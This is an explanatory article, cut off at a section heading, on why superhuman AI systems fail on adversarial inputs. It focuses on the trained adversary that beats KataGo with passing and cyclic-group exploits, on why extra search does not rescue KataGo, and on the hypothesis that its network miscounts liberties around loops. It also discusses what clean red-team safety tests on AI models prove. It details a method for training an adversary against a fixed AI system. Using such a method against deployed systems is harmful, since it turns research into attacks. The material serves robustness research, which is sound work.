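# Why AI systems that outperform people on typical inputs can still lose to simple adversarial strategies

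## What average-case and worst-case performance mean

The Go program KataGo is stronger than any human player, yet it loses to a strategy that amateurs can defeat. Wang, Gleave and colleagues found the strategy by training a second program solely to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo set to play at superhuman strength, but it lost to one of the researchers who built it, a novice at Go.

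Similar gaps between usual and worst behaviour occur in image classifiers, language models and weather forecasting. In research on these gaps, an adversary is a person or program that chooses inputs or moves to make a particular system fail, and the victim is the system under attack, which stays fixed. A blind spot is a kind of input that a system consistently misjudges although it handles similar inputs well.

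### Expected loss and maximum loss

Take a system m that receives an input x and returns an answer m(x), and let y be the right answer. A loss ℓ puts a number on how bad the answer is. For a classifier it might be 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. Average-case performance is the expected loss on inputs from the distribution D that the system usually meets:

average-case loss = E[ℓ(m(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from D

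Worst-case performance is the largest loss on any input in a stated set S:

worst-case loss = max ℓ(m(x), y), over all x in S

A worst-case claim means little without a definition of S. For a Go program, S could be every position that legal play can reach, and for an image classifier, every picture that differs from some photograph by less than a fixed amount. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) start from every input that D can produce, however rarely. They note that a model with a low expected loss may still do arbitrarily badly on any single input. A classifier that mislabels one of a million equally likely images has an average loss of 0.000001 and a worst-case loss of 1, the same worst case as a classifier that is always wrong.

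The average is also easier to find than the maximum. A random sample from D gives a fair estimate of the average. Finding the maximum requires searching through S, and the computation needed for an exhaustive search can grow exponentially with the number of values in an input.

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable weights. Training usually changes those weights step by step to reduce the average loss over a set of examples. Inputs that are rare in the examples contribute almost nothing to that average, so training does little to correct errors on them. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual outcome as "accurate, yet brittle".

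### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a program plays 10,000 typical games without a failure. If it fails with probability p in each game, independently, the chance of this record is (1 − p)^10,000. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/10,000, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.03%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. Medical researchers use it for side effects that did not appear in a drug trial, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to weighing such trials, warns that detecting zero events does not show that a treatment is harmless.

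The bound holds for games drawn the same way as the 10,000 test games, but doesn't cover positions that an opponent can steer towards. If KataGo misplayed a type of position that came up once in ten million ordinary games, a test of 10,000 games would have about a 0.1% chance of including it. The reported limit of 0.03% would be correct, but an opponent who knew how to bring about that position could still win every game.

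Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to safety tests in which testers send an AI model a list of harmful requests. If a model misbehaves on 1% of such requests, a test of 299 has less than a 5% chance of finding no failures. A clean result is weaker evidence when failures are rarer. With 520 requests, a clean result is 0.77 times as likely if the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 as if it is 1 in 2,000. A ratio of 1 would be no evidence at all, so the test barely distinguishes the two rates. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, adds that the test inputs must also represent the inputs the system will face in use, which no sample size can guarantee. An adversary violates this condition by seeking out inputs that make the system fail.

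Random testing can miss failures even when they occur on ordinary inputs. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained controllers to keep a simulated humanoid standing. From random starting poses, the median controller fell about once in 110,000 trials. The researchers then trained a separate network to predict falls, using records from earlier, clumsier stages of the same training run. For each trial, their adversary drew many starting poses from the ordinary distribution and ran only the one the network rated most likely to cause a fall. It needed about 33 trials to produce a fall.

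Random testing could have produced every pose in that experiment, so the adversary changed only the order in which poses were tested. Training had used just under 300,000 trials. A random test of that size would still have had about a 6% chance of producing no falls, and few evaluations run for as long as training does. The method depends on the weaker controllers failing in ways related to the final controller's failures, because otherwise the predictor has nothing useful to learn from.

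### Go and the programs that play it

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and when the opponent fills the last one, the whole group is captured and removed from the board. A single stone in the open has four liberties. A large group may have dozens, but the opponent can still capture it by surrounding it.

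A surrounded group can survive if it has eyes, which are empty points enclosed by its own stones. An opponent's stone placed inside an eye has no liberties, so the move works only if it takes the group's last liberty and captures it. If a group has two separate eyes, filling one still leaves the other as a liberty, so the opponent can never capture the group. Much of the skill in Go is judging, many moves ahead, which groups will live. The game ends when both players pass in succession. Under the rules in the KataGo experiments, each side then scores its stones on the board and the empty points it surrounds, and White gets 6.5 extra points for moving second, which rules out draws.

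KataGo, which the computer scientist David Wu first released in 2019, uses a neural network with two main outputs. The policy head gives each possible next move a probability, and the value head estimates who will win from the current position. A tree search runs on top of the network, trying promising moves and the likely replies, then evaluating the resulting positions. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu compares this search to the "reading" that human players do.

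The search builds its tree one position at a time. On the program's own turns it follows the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + α · P(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c))

Here V(c) is the average value estimate of the positions already examined after c, P(c) is the policy head's probability for c, N is the number of positions examined from the current point onwards, n(c) is the number examined after c, and α is a constant. The left-hand term favours moves with high value estimates so far. The right-hand term favours moves that have a high probability from the policy head but that the search has hardly tried, and it shrinks as n(c) grows. On the opponent's turns, the search reverses the rule and follows replies that are bad for the program. After the search, the program tends to play the move it has examined the most positions after. The total number of positions it examines before each move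 is called its number of visits.

Because V(c) is an average of the same network's estimates, a blind spot in the value head carries over into the search. More visits help once the search reaches positions the network evaluates correctly, or the end of the game.

The network learns through self-play, in which the program uses search to play better than the network could alone. Training then adjusts the policy head to predict the moves favored by the search and the value head to predict who won. The improved network makes the search better in the next round, and the process repeats. The version of KataGo that Wang and colleagues attacked had learned from about 57 million games.

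Self-play can leave weaknesses in a program's worst-case play because the program is its own opponent and won't exploit a mistake it can't detect. There was still a reasonable argument that self-play should produce good worst-case play without further effort. The opponent always plays to win, so an easily found weakness loses games and training removes it. Idealised forms of self-play have also been proved to converge to unexploitable play.

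### Exploitability

For games between two players in which one side's gain is the other's loss, the worst case has its own measure. Every such game has a minimax value, the expected payoff that each side can guarantee itself against any opponent. A best response to a fixed strategy s is the opposing strategy that wins the most against it. Exploitability is the difference between the two:

exploitability(s) = max over t of u(t, s) − v

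where u(t, s) is the opponent's expected payoff when it plays t against s, and v is the opponent's minimax value. In the words of Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, it is the amount that a best-responding adversary "wins beyond its game value".

Rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, has a value of zero. A player who throws each sign a third of the time has an exploitability of zero. Against an opponent who always throws paper, a player who throws rock 40% of the time and the other signs 30% each loses an average of 0.1 points a round, and one who always throws rock loses a full point. All three players break even on average against an opponent who picks at random, even though their exploitability ranges from zero to one, the maximum.

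Exploitability can be a coarse measure in a game like Go, where a single losing line is enough to make a program maximally exploitable. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) compares a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, though the first is clearly better. The paper therefore suggests measuring how hard the exploit is to learn, for instance by how much training it takes. Wang and colleagues likewise report both their attack's win rate and the computation it used, which was about 14% of what went into KataGo.

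No one thought KataGo played perfectly, so a strategy that beat it was bound to exist. A stronger Go player, for example, could win through general skill. Wang and colleagues looked instead for an adversary that beats KataGo but loses to an ordinary player whom KataGo beats. This pattern indicates that the adversary wins by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo rather than by being better at Go.

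In small games a computer can work out the best response exactly, but Go has roughly 10^172 possible positions, too many for this. Researchers instead hold the victim fixed and train an adversary against it by trial and error. A true best response would do at least as well as this adversary, so the adversary's winnings give only a lower bound on exploitability. The gap can be wide. Against a poker strategy that always calls, the adversary trained by Timbers and colleagues recovered 69% of the true exploitability. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), which trains adversaries against a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, presents its scores as a lower bound for the same reason. Similarly, for image classifiers, *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* treats any attack as giving a lower bound on the true worst-case loss. A successful attack therefore proves that a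 weakness exists, but a failed one may only mean that the attacker was not good enough.

In adversarial training, developers take inputs an adversary has found that make a model fail, add them to its training data with the right answers, and train it again. For image classifiers, this often means searching for the worst small change to each picture during training and minimising the loss on the changed picture. Robey and colleagues accept that the technique works in practice but call it overly conservative, since guarding against every possible change can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. They propose guarding against most changes instead, which works better against random disturbances than against an opponent who searches for the exceptions.

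### The dispute over the word "superhuman"

The case for calling KataGo superhuman rests on ratings. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network they attacked plays like a weak professional without search and passes the best humans at around 128 visits per move. At 512 visits, they put it more than 600 Elo points above the top-ranked player, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games in eleven. They anchor the estimate to another program, ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals, though they point out that a 20–0 record by itself guarantees a win rate of only about 83%. They also have to assume that strength is transitive, so that whoever beats a stronger player will also beat a weaker one, and their own adversary is an exception to this.

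KataGo's results in normal games still stand, but a rating measures average-case performance because it summarises play against the opponents a program happened to meet. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024), Adam Gleave, who co-led the attack and heads the research organisation FAR AI, was asked whether "superhuman" still made sense when people could learn the adversary's trick and win with it. Gleave had wrestled with the question, and answered that the team now says "typically superhuman". Wu described strong Go programs as "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

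The two agree about the facts, but Wu's wording is more exact because it specifies the measure on which the claim holds. KataGo loses to the adversary's strategy whenever an opponent knows how to set it up, whereas "typically" could suggest that it loses occasionally and at random.

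## How a weak program beats the superhuman Go player KataGo

In July 2026, KataGo played a three-game match in Seoul against Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player in the world. Shin had a two-stone handicap, so he started each game with two black stones on the board. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报), valued this head start at about 17 points. Shin also had five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns.

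Shin lost the first game badly, won the second by 4.5 points and won the third by 11.5. Few people had expected this. KataGo had dominated earlier two-stone games against professionals, according to the news site Guancha (观察者网) in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), and many in the Go world would have considered a single win for Shin a success. The Korean daily Seoul Shinmun (서울신문), in *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’* (2026), attributed the comeback to a strategy of avoiding fights and securing territory.

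Three games are a small sample, but they suggest that the best human player needs about two stones to compete with KataGo at that speed. Shin played soundly and cautiously in the games he won. The adversary that Wang and colleagues trained in 2022 received no handicap stones and played badly by normal standards, yet it won nearly every game against the version of KataGo they attacked.

### Training a program against a single opponent

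During a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. In training, it also had what Wang and colleagues call gray-box access, which means it could submit any board position to KataGo's network and read the outputs but could not inspect the weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this much access, and KataGo is free to download.

Wang and colleagues started the adversary's network from random weights rather than from a copy of KataGo. Using a copy would have required access to KataGo's weights. They also wanted a program that would look for weaknesses, and a copy might just have become a slightly stronger Go player. The adversary's network was far smaller than KataGo's and needed about a fiftieth of the computation to evaluate a position.

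A random network loses almost every game against a strong opponent, so it learns very little from wins and losses alone. KataGo's training method partly solves this problem because the network also learns to predict details such as which player will own each point at the end of the game. It can learn to predict these details even from games it loses.

The researchers also raised the difficulty in stages. The adversary first faced an early, weak KataGo network that played without search. Once it won more than half its games, it moved on to a later network. In the longer of their two main training runs, the adversary worked through eleven networks, ending with the strongest available. The researchers then kept that network and increased its search, roughly doubling it at each stage from 2 visits per move to 131,072. The adversary had to win 75% of its games to pass each of these later stages.

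Two further changes turned an ordinary self-play method into an attack. First, the adversary's network trained only on positions where the adversary was to move. Training on KataGo's moves too would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

Second, the researchers changed the search. KataGo's usual search assumes strong replies, so it would reject a trap that a good opponent could easily escape. The adversary's search instead samples the reply in each simulated position from the move probabilities given by KataGo's policy head. If KataGo's network tends to answer a certain threat badly, moves that lead to that threat get a high value, however poor they would be against anyone else.

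This simulation treats KataGo as if it played without search. An accurate simulation would repeat KataGo's full search for every simulated reply. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for KataGo, a single move could take almost 2.5 million evaluations. Wang and colleagues used the version that needs less computation for training and most of their tests.

### The passing exploit

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's strongest network playing without search, which is about as strong as a top-100 European player. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100, a graphics processor common in AI research, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

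*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) explains how a weak adversary program beat KataGo. The adversary secures one corner and lets KataGo take the rest of the board. It then places a few stones inside KataGo's area and passes. KataGo, which seems to have far more territory, passes too, and the game ends.

Two human players would agree at this point that the stray stones were dead, remove them and give KataGo the win. The computer rules in the experiment remove only stones that will die whatever happens next, and these could have lived if KataGo had ignored them. The rules also count an empty area for a player only if it touches no stones of the other colour. The stray stones therefore cancel most of KataGo's territory, while the adversary's corner counts in full.

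In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its final move in every game, its value head estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5%. On average, the network predicted a win by about 134 points when it was one move away from losing by 86. Passing is reasonable with a lead of 134 points, so the error was in the evaluation.

Some Go players doubted that this was a real weakness, since it depends on a scoring convention that people do not use. But KataGo had trained under these rules more often than under any others, and the researchers had switched off its optional features for human-style scoring. The better criticism is that a small amount of search by KataGo was enough to defeat the exploit in most games. At 8 visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%. An adversary that simulated KataGo's search exactly won 88% of games at 8 visits, but only 8% at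 16 visits.

Wang and colleagues added a hand-written rule that barred KataGo from passing while it still had a legal move outside its own secure territory. The patched program won all 1,000 games against the first adversary. It was nearly as strong as before, winning 461 of 1,000 games against the unpatched version when both used 2,048 visits.

The patch had its own flaw. Go has standoffs, called seki, where the player who moves first loses stones, so neither should play there. When the patched program had no other moves left, it had to play in these areas and lose its stones. Another adversary learned to set up these standoffs, though it lost to the unpatched KataGo.

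### The cyclic exploit

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched program. It won all 1,048 test games against KataGo without search. It also won all 1,000 games against the unpatched network, so its success did not depend on the patch.

Training the weak program took 2,223 V100 GPU days, or 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It played about 1 million games in training, less than 2% of KataGo's total. Each game took a lot of computation because KataGo searched many positions per move in the later stages of training.

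The adversary developed its winning method gradually. After about 220 million training steps, it was beating a version of KataGo that played without search by capturing large groups that were short of liberties. This almost never worked when KataGo used 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps, the adversary relied mainly on cyclic groups, which are connected groups that form a large loop. It did not consistently beat KataGo with substantial search until about 500 million steps.

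The team's Go expert analysed one game that shows the method. KataGo plays Black with 1,600 visits per move, and the adversary plays White. White opens poorly, and before move 10 KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at over 90%. A strong human player would also have a large advantage from this position.

At move 20, White starts a small group in one quarter of the board. The group is dead by normal standards because it has no room to form two eyes. Elsewhere, White plays close to the edges and leaves the centre to Black. The expert suspected that this helped White later, because KataGo tends not to answer White's moves in areas where Black is already strong.

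From move 74, White uses the apparently dead stones as the core of a trap. Black's stones form a ring around them, and over more than 100 moves White builds a second ring around Black's. Black has simple moves that would save its ring and keep a huge lead, and the expert thought that someone who had played for only a few months might find one. Black never plays any of them, and White's move 189 makes the capture of Black's ring unavoidable. The game continues for another 109 moves, but Black cannot recover the loss.

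In games like this, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until very late, often until one move before the capture. In some games the estimate swings wildly before it settles on a loss. The adversary's estimates for the same games change more slowly and are less extreme.

The adversary gives away most of the board to build the trap, so the final scores are rarely close. The researchers' project site, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists games against KataGo with 4,096 visits that the adversary won by between 47.5 and 133.5 points, and others that it lost by 155.5 and 231.5 points.

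The loop makes the network evaluate the position incorrectly, probably because the network miscounts the cyclic group's liberties. The adversary's results on smaller boards fit this explanation. It builds loops only on boards of at least 12 by 12, and it wins only on those boards.

### Why more search does not prevent the loss

Search might be expected to correct a bad first impression, since it checks what happens after each move. It stopped the passing exploit almost at once. Against the cyclic exploit it helped much less:

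| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | Unpatched | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Unpatched | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Unpatched | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Unpatched | 50 | 72% |

The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, and ELF OpenGo used about 80,000 in its games against leading professionals. The last two rates come from only 50 games each, so their 95% confidence intervals overlap, at roughly 69–91% and 58–84%, but the fall from 97.3% at 4,096 visits is too large to be due to chance.

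The search relies on the same two heads that misjudge the position. Suppose that Black's ring will die unless Black saves it now, and that the capture is eight moves away. Any line of play that stops before the capture ends in a position that the value head scores as an almost certain win. The saving move and an irrelevant move elsewhere then both have an average value of about 0.99, on a scale from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. Because these values are so close, the search mostly follows the policy head's probabilities. Those probabilities do little to favor the saving move, because the policy head learned from earlier searches that relied on the same kind of evaluation.

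The capturing sequence is the opponent's strongest reply, but the search has to try it to discover this, and a network that evaluates the ring as safe can rate every move before the last as pointless. Averaging also hides the first signs of the capture. If the search has examined 1,000 positions after a move, and 10 of them show the capture with a value of 0.01 while the rest score 0.99, the average is still 0.98. Further visits go increasingly to the losing line and lower the average, and with unlimited search KataGo would play perfectly.

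Wang and colleagues measured how much search this correction takes. Their Go expert reviewed ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. When the team reran those positions with more visits, KataGo ranked a winning move first in two of the ten at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000, seven at 250,000 and eight at 500,000.

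Those games may overstate how well this defence works, because they came from an earlier version of the adversary, which had trained against KataGo at no more than 256 visits. The final version set deeper traps. The researchers compared 25 wins by the earlier adversary with 25 by the final one against KataGo at 10 million visits. The average number of moves between KataGo's last chance to avoid the capture and the capture itself rose from 6.4 to 8.4. A longer trap is much harder to find by search because the number of possible lines of play multiplies with each move.

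The team also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits per move and gave it 1 billion visits on each. It still chose a losing move in all five. Wang and colleagues conclude that search makes KataGo harder to exploit but is not a practical solution on its own.

The published win rates may understate KataGo's weakness. The adversary lost nine of its 50 games against KataGo with 1 million visits, and in five of those it had reached a winning position before letting KataGo escape. This happened partly because the adversary saves compute by simulating KataGo without search. It can then delay capturing a group because the simulation predicts that KataGo will leave it undefended. When the researchers reran those five positions with some of KataGo's search included in the simulation, the adversary found a winning move in every one. If it had won all five games, its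 record would have been 46 wins out of 50 instead of 41.

The adversary did best when its own search used between 128 and 600 visits, and searching further may have made it slightly worse.

### Amateurs and other programs

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. A novice on the research team beat the cyclic adversary twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The researchers then put the adversary on KGS, an online Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games against the public and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level.

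These tests were slightly unfair to the adversary because its search still simulated KataGo when it played people. Wang and colleagues doubt that an accurate model of its human opponents would have helped much, since the adversary was poor at exploiting some other versions of KataGo.

One of those was a very early and much weaker network. As the adversary improved against KataGo's later networks, its win rate against this one fell. The team's expert suspected that the early network judged the threatened groups no better than the later ones did but, like human beginners, made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead. Some of those moves happened to save the group. A stronger program has learned not to waste moves this way, which is normally an advantage.

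The researchers also ran the cyclic adversary, without retraining it, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Even the best human players almost never beat either program. In an online discussion, one of the researchers calculated that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would belong in the top 250.

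David Wu, KataGo's creator, tested whether the adversary had low win rates against other programs because they judge loops better. He ran Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on positions with cyclic groups, and reported in the same discussion that all three severely misjudged them. Wu thought the adversary did worse mainly because it had trained only against KataGo. Programs can choose differently between moves that seem equally good, which can disrupt a trap designed around how one program plays.

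Timbers and colleagues had already used a similar method against a replica of AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned Go through self-play. Their adversary also consulted the victim's policy during its search and played against a victim whose search increased in stages. It won 90% of games when the replica did not search and 65% when the replica used 800 visits.

That victim's strength is hard to judge because it never played KataGo or a human. Several indirect estimates by Wang and colleagues ranged from about 300th in the world to slightly better than any human. Their own results add something new because the program they attacked, KataGo with 10 million visits, is superhuman by any estimate. Gleave and colleagues see the two attacks together as strong evidence of a weakness in the AlphaZero approach itself, but this evidence does not separate the effect of self-play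 from that of the kind of network these programs use.

### Winning by hand, and the objection about cost

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert and a strong amateur, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. Pelrine builds a small group that the program will surround, then encircles the program's surrounding stones and secures their capture before the program defends them. Pelrine also needs enough territory elsewhere for the capture to decide the game.

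Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. On the KGS server, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo run by someone outside the team. It was the strongest program available on the server at the time. Pelrine also won games in which the program started with three, five and finally nine extra stones. According to Wang and colleagues, a professional given nine extra stones would beat any opponent virtually every time.

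Shin, the best player in the world, received two handicap stones from KataGo and won two games out of three. In the nine-stone game, a much weaker player gave nine stones to a version of KataGo and won. The programs and conditions were different, so the results are not exactly comparable, but the difference is far too large to come from general skill at Go.

Some readers thought the original result was less surprising than it sounded. One online commenter pointed out that the adversary had used 7–14% as much computation as KataGo's training, so a program with large resources had found the weakness. The commenter compared this to building a simulator of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen and searching for a way to beat it by querying it millions of times. On this view, it is doubtful that a person who then played the winning moves against Carlsen would really be the one beating him.

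The objection is right that the weakness was hard to find. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it to practise and to analyse games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited either weakness. But an attack trained with less computation would still have worked fairly well. An earlier version of the cyclic adversary, trained with 4.7% of the computation used to train KataGo, won 65% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. The version trained with 7.6% won 94%.

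The computation also did not make the adversary good at Go in general, since it still loses to beginners. The researchers' main reply is that people can learn the strategy and repeat it. Pelrine did so using only the adversary's game records and a good knowledge of Go, without access to KataGo's network during play or a large supply of test games. Since then, other players have used the same plan by hand to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, a strong Chinese program. Those players did not have to repeat the computation used to find the weakness.

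## Why Go networks misjudge groups that form a loop

Soon after the cyclic attack became public, KataGo's creator, David Wu, proposed that the program misjudges rings of stones because of how its neural network moves information around the board.

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which stores a set of numbers for every point on the board and updates them in a series of layers. In each layer, the new numbers at a point depend on the old numbers in the 3-by-3 square centred on it. Information from further away moves only one point per layer, which Wu compared to a game of telephone, so it takes 18 layers to cross a full-size board. Training sets each layer's weights separately, so the network has to learn to pass the information on at every layer.

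### Counting liberties by passing messages

Connected stones share their liberties, so to judge one stone the network needs information about others that may be far away. Wu suggested that training could easily produce a method in which each stone passes a running total of liberties to the next. For example, if a stone receives a count of three from its eastern neighbour and has an empty point to its north, it passes a count of four to its western neighbour. Counts also pass from west to east, and adding the counts from both sides to a stone's own liberties gives the total for the group.

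This method works for a group shaped like a tree, whose branches never rejoin. Every report starts at the tip of a branch and passes each stone once. A loop has no tip, so a report can travel around it and collect the same liberties again.

An invented example shows how quickly the error grows. Take a ring of 12 black stones with four liberties, and credit each liberty to one of the stones next to it. Number the stones in order around the ring, and let l(i) be the number of liberties credited to stone i. After t layers, the report that reaches stone i from one direction is

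R(i, t) = l(i) + l(i − 1) + … + l(i − t + 1)

where stone 12 comes before stone 1. After 12 layers, the sum includes every stone once and equals 4, which is correct. After 24 layers it is 8, and after 36 layers it is 12. If the same 12 stones stood in a straight row, the report would reach the end of the row and stay at 4.

Suppose White needs four moves to capture this ring, and Black needs six to capture the white stones around it. Black will lose that race, but a network that counts 12 liberties for the ring will predict an easy win for Black. Rings in real games are usually longer, so a report travels around them fewer times before the network runs out of layers. Even so, counting each liberty twice could make the network predict a win in a lost race.

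To handle loops correctly, the network would have to attach more information to each report, such as where its liberties came from. Wu expected this to be harder to learn and to use more of the network's capacity. Small loops, such as the stones around a one-point eye, cause no trouble because a few layers can cover the whole shape and such loops appear in almost every game.

KataGo is not quite as local as this account implies. In an interview on the podcast All Things Go, which Go Magic published in edited form, Wu said that one of the first improvements in KataGo was letting the network combine information from the whole board within a single layer. This helps it take account of who is ahead, for example. But a summary of the whole board doesn't show which stones a particular report has already passed.

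Wang and colleagues also note that KataGo computes liberty counts with ordinary code and feeds them to the network. The network could still misjudge a group's strength, which also depends on the group's eyes and on whether its separate chains can connect. Wu's other version of the hypothesis, posted under the username lightvector in *Ars Technica article about go*, allows for this because it describes a network that moves along a group in every direction and adds up eyes, liberties or both.

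### What happens when the loop is broken

One participant in the online discussion doubted that loops fully explained the misjudgments, because KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a surrounded group has liberties inside it. Wu replied that this supported the hypothesis, since the program fails only when the surrounding stones form a large loop.

Wu compared positions in which black stones surround a white group. In some, the black stones formed a closed ring. In others, Wu cut the ring at a point where black and white stones cross diagonally, which broke the loop without letting the white group out. KataGo consistently misjudged the closed rings but had no difficulty with the broken ones. This held whether the ring's liberties were outside it or shared with the group inside.

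Wang and colleagues made even smaller edits, switching the colour of one stone or two adjacent stones, or moving a stone by one intersection. They chose edits that changed the score by at most one point and didn't affect the best moves or the fate of any group. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the position very differently depending on whether the ring was closed. They also show a position that KataGo misjudges even though the ring is missing one stone.

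These edits are good evidence that the loop triggers the error, but weaker evidence that the network overcounts liberties, because any method that misjudged loops could produce the same results.

Several independently trained programs share the weakness, including Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo. According to a member of Wang's team, a video also shows FineArt and Golaxy, another strong Chinese program, misjudging positions with rings. Wu knew about the problem before the attack, but Wang and colleagues learned of it only after their adversary had found it. Writing as lightvector, Wu said that ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero had struggled with ring-shaped groups in tests a couple of years earlier, and that the adversary was the first program to seek out these positions automatically.

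All these programs used convolutional networks, and their training games probably contained few large loops. Wu estimated that large loops whose safety is in doubt occur in less than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only once every few years. Even when such a loop occurs, the group often survives for some other reason, so a network that overcounts its liberties still predicts the right result. KataGo's developers later started a few tenths of a percent of its self-play games from positions with loops, and its evaluations of many such positions changed dramatically within two months. Wu took this as a sign that loops had previously appeared in a much smaller share of the training games.

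Wu was more than 70% confident that convolution and scarce data were the main reasons for the weakness, even if the details of the counting method turned out to be wrong.

### Real eyes, false eyes and the two-headed dragon

In the podcast interview that Go Magic published, Wu was more cautious, saying that people were not entirely sure why networks make this mistake. Wu still thought that rare shapes and simple rules were the main causes, but this time gave an example about eyes.

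An eye is false if the opponent can force its owner to fill it, usually by threatening to capture some of the stones around it. As a rough rule, players treat an eye as false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it, and as real otherwise. This rule is based only on the eye's immediate surroundings, so it doesn't account for whether the stones around the eye connect somewhere else.

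In a shape called the two-headed dragon, a group seems to have only two false eyes but lives anyway. In a simple version, two chains of black stones meet at two eyes and form a loop. The chains touch only diagonally at each eye, so both eyes count as false under the corner rule. But each chain borders both eyes, so White can never capture either chain.

In this shape, the corner rule makes a living group look dead. The cyclic attack relies on the opposite error, where KataGo evaluates a doomed ring as alive. The corner rule alone therefore can't explain the attack, whereas an inflated liberty count would produce an error in the right direction. Both rules work for ordinary groups but can fail when a group connects back to itself.

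Wu pointed out that the two-headed dragon also confuses people at first, but they usually understand it quickly once someone explains it. A network seems to need many examples covering the different ways such a position can arise.

### Is a liberty a natural concept?

Some AI researchers think that certain concepts are natural, meaning that very different learners will all arrive at them. Liberties look like a good candidate because they are central to the short rules of Go. In the discussion of Wu's hypothesis, one commenter argued that KataGo is evidence against this view, because it seemed to have learned a concept that matches liberties almost perfectly in normal play but differs enough for much weaker players to exploit. Another commenter thought that KataGo had almost learned the natural concept, and that making the network more robust would probably bring it closer.

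Wu replied that there are two simple concepts here:

- The first is the number of different empty points next to the group.
- The second is a running sum. It starts with the liberties next to one stone, adds those next to each neighbouring stone of the group, and continues outwards without turning straight back. It also includes a correction for empty points that the group touches from several sides.

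The first is more elegant mathematically, but the second is easier to compute because it needs no record of the points already counted. Programmers make a similar mistake when they write code to explore a network of connected items and forget to check which items it has visited, so the code works on trees but fails on networks that contain loops.

Wu argued that because the two concepts agree on nearly every position in normal play, a network could adopt whichever is slightly easier to learn. This was a hypothesis, and Wu offered no direct evidence that KataGo computes the second concept.

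The rule for capturing stones does little to help a network distinguish a correct count of a group's liberties from one that counts them again each time information travels around the loop. Both counts are zero when the group has no liberties. The difference matters only for judging how far a group is from capture.

If Wu is right, the case is evidence against the view that a simple definition and millions of games are enough for a learner to find a concept. It is weaker evidence against a version of that view that also considers how hard the concept is to compute and how often the training data distinguish it from the alternatives.

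### Looking inside the network

Wang and colleagues looked for signs of the error in the numbers KataGo computes between its input and output. They ran the network without search on pairs of positions that differed only in one or two stones, one with a closed ring and one with a broken ring. Each layer of the version they attacked has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board.

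At layer 26 of about 40, two or three channels had very different values across the entire board depending on whether the ring was closed. No earlier layer showed a comparable pattern. As a check, the researchers made a similarly small change to a position in which the ring was already broken, and these channels no longer stood out. When they used a ring that was safe anyway, the difference was weaker but still visible.

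Wang and colleagues also compared this version of KataGo with a later one that had trained on some positions with loops. The same channels at layer 26 differed between the two, but the versions had already begun to diverge at around layer 11, and the gap became pronounced from about layer 21. They therefore say that the channels at layer 26 may not be the root cause of the problem.

A difference that appears in late layers fits Wu's hypothesis, since information needs many layers to travel round a large ring. It would also fit other explanations, such as the network combining information about the whole ring only in its later layers. The study shows where the network responds to loops, but not what it is calculating. Changing those channels directly and seeing whether the evaluation improves would be a stronger test, and Wang and colleagues suggest the channels as a possible target for such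 changes.

### A Go program without convolution

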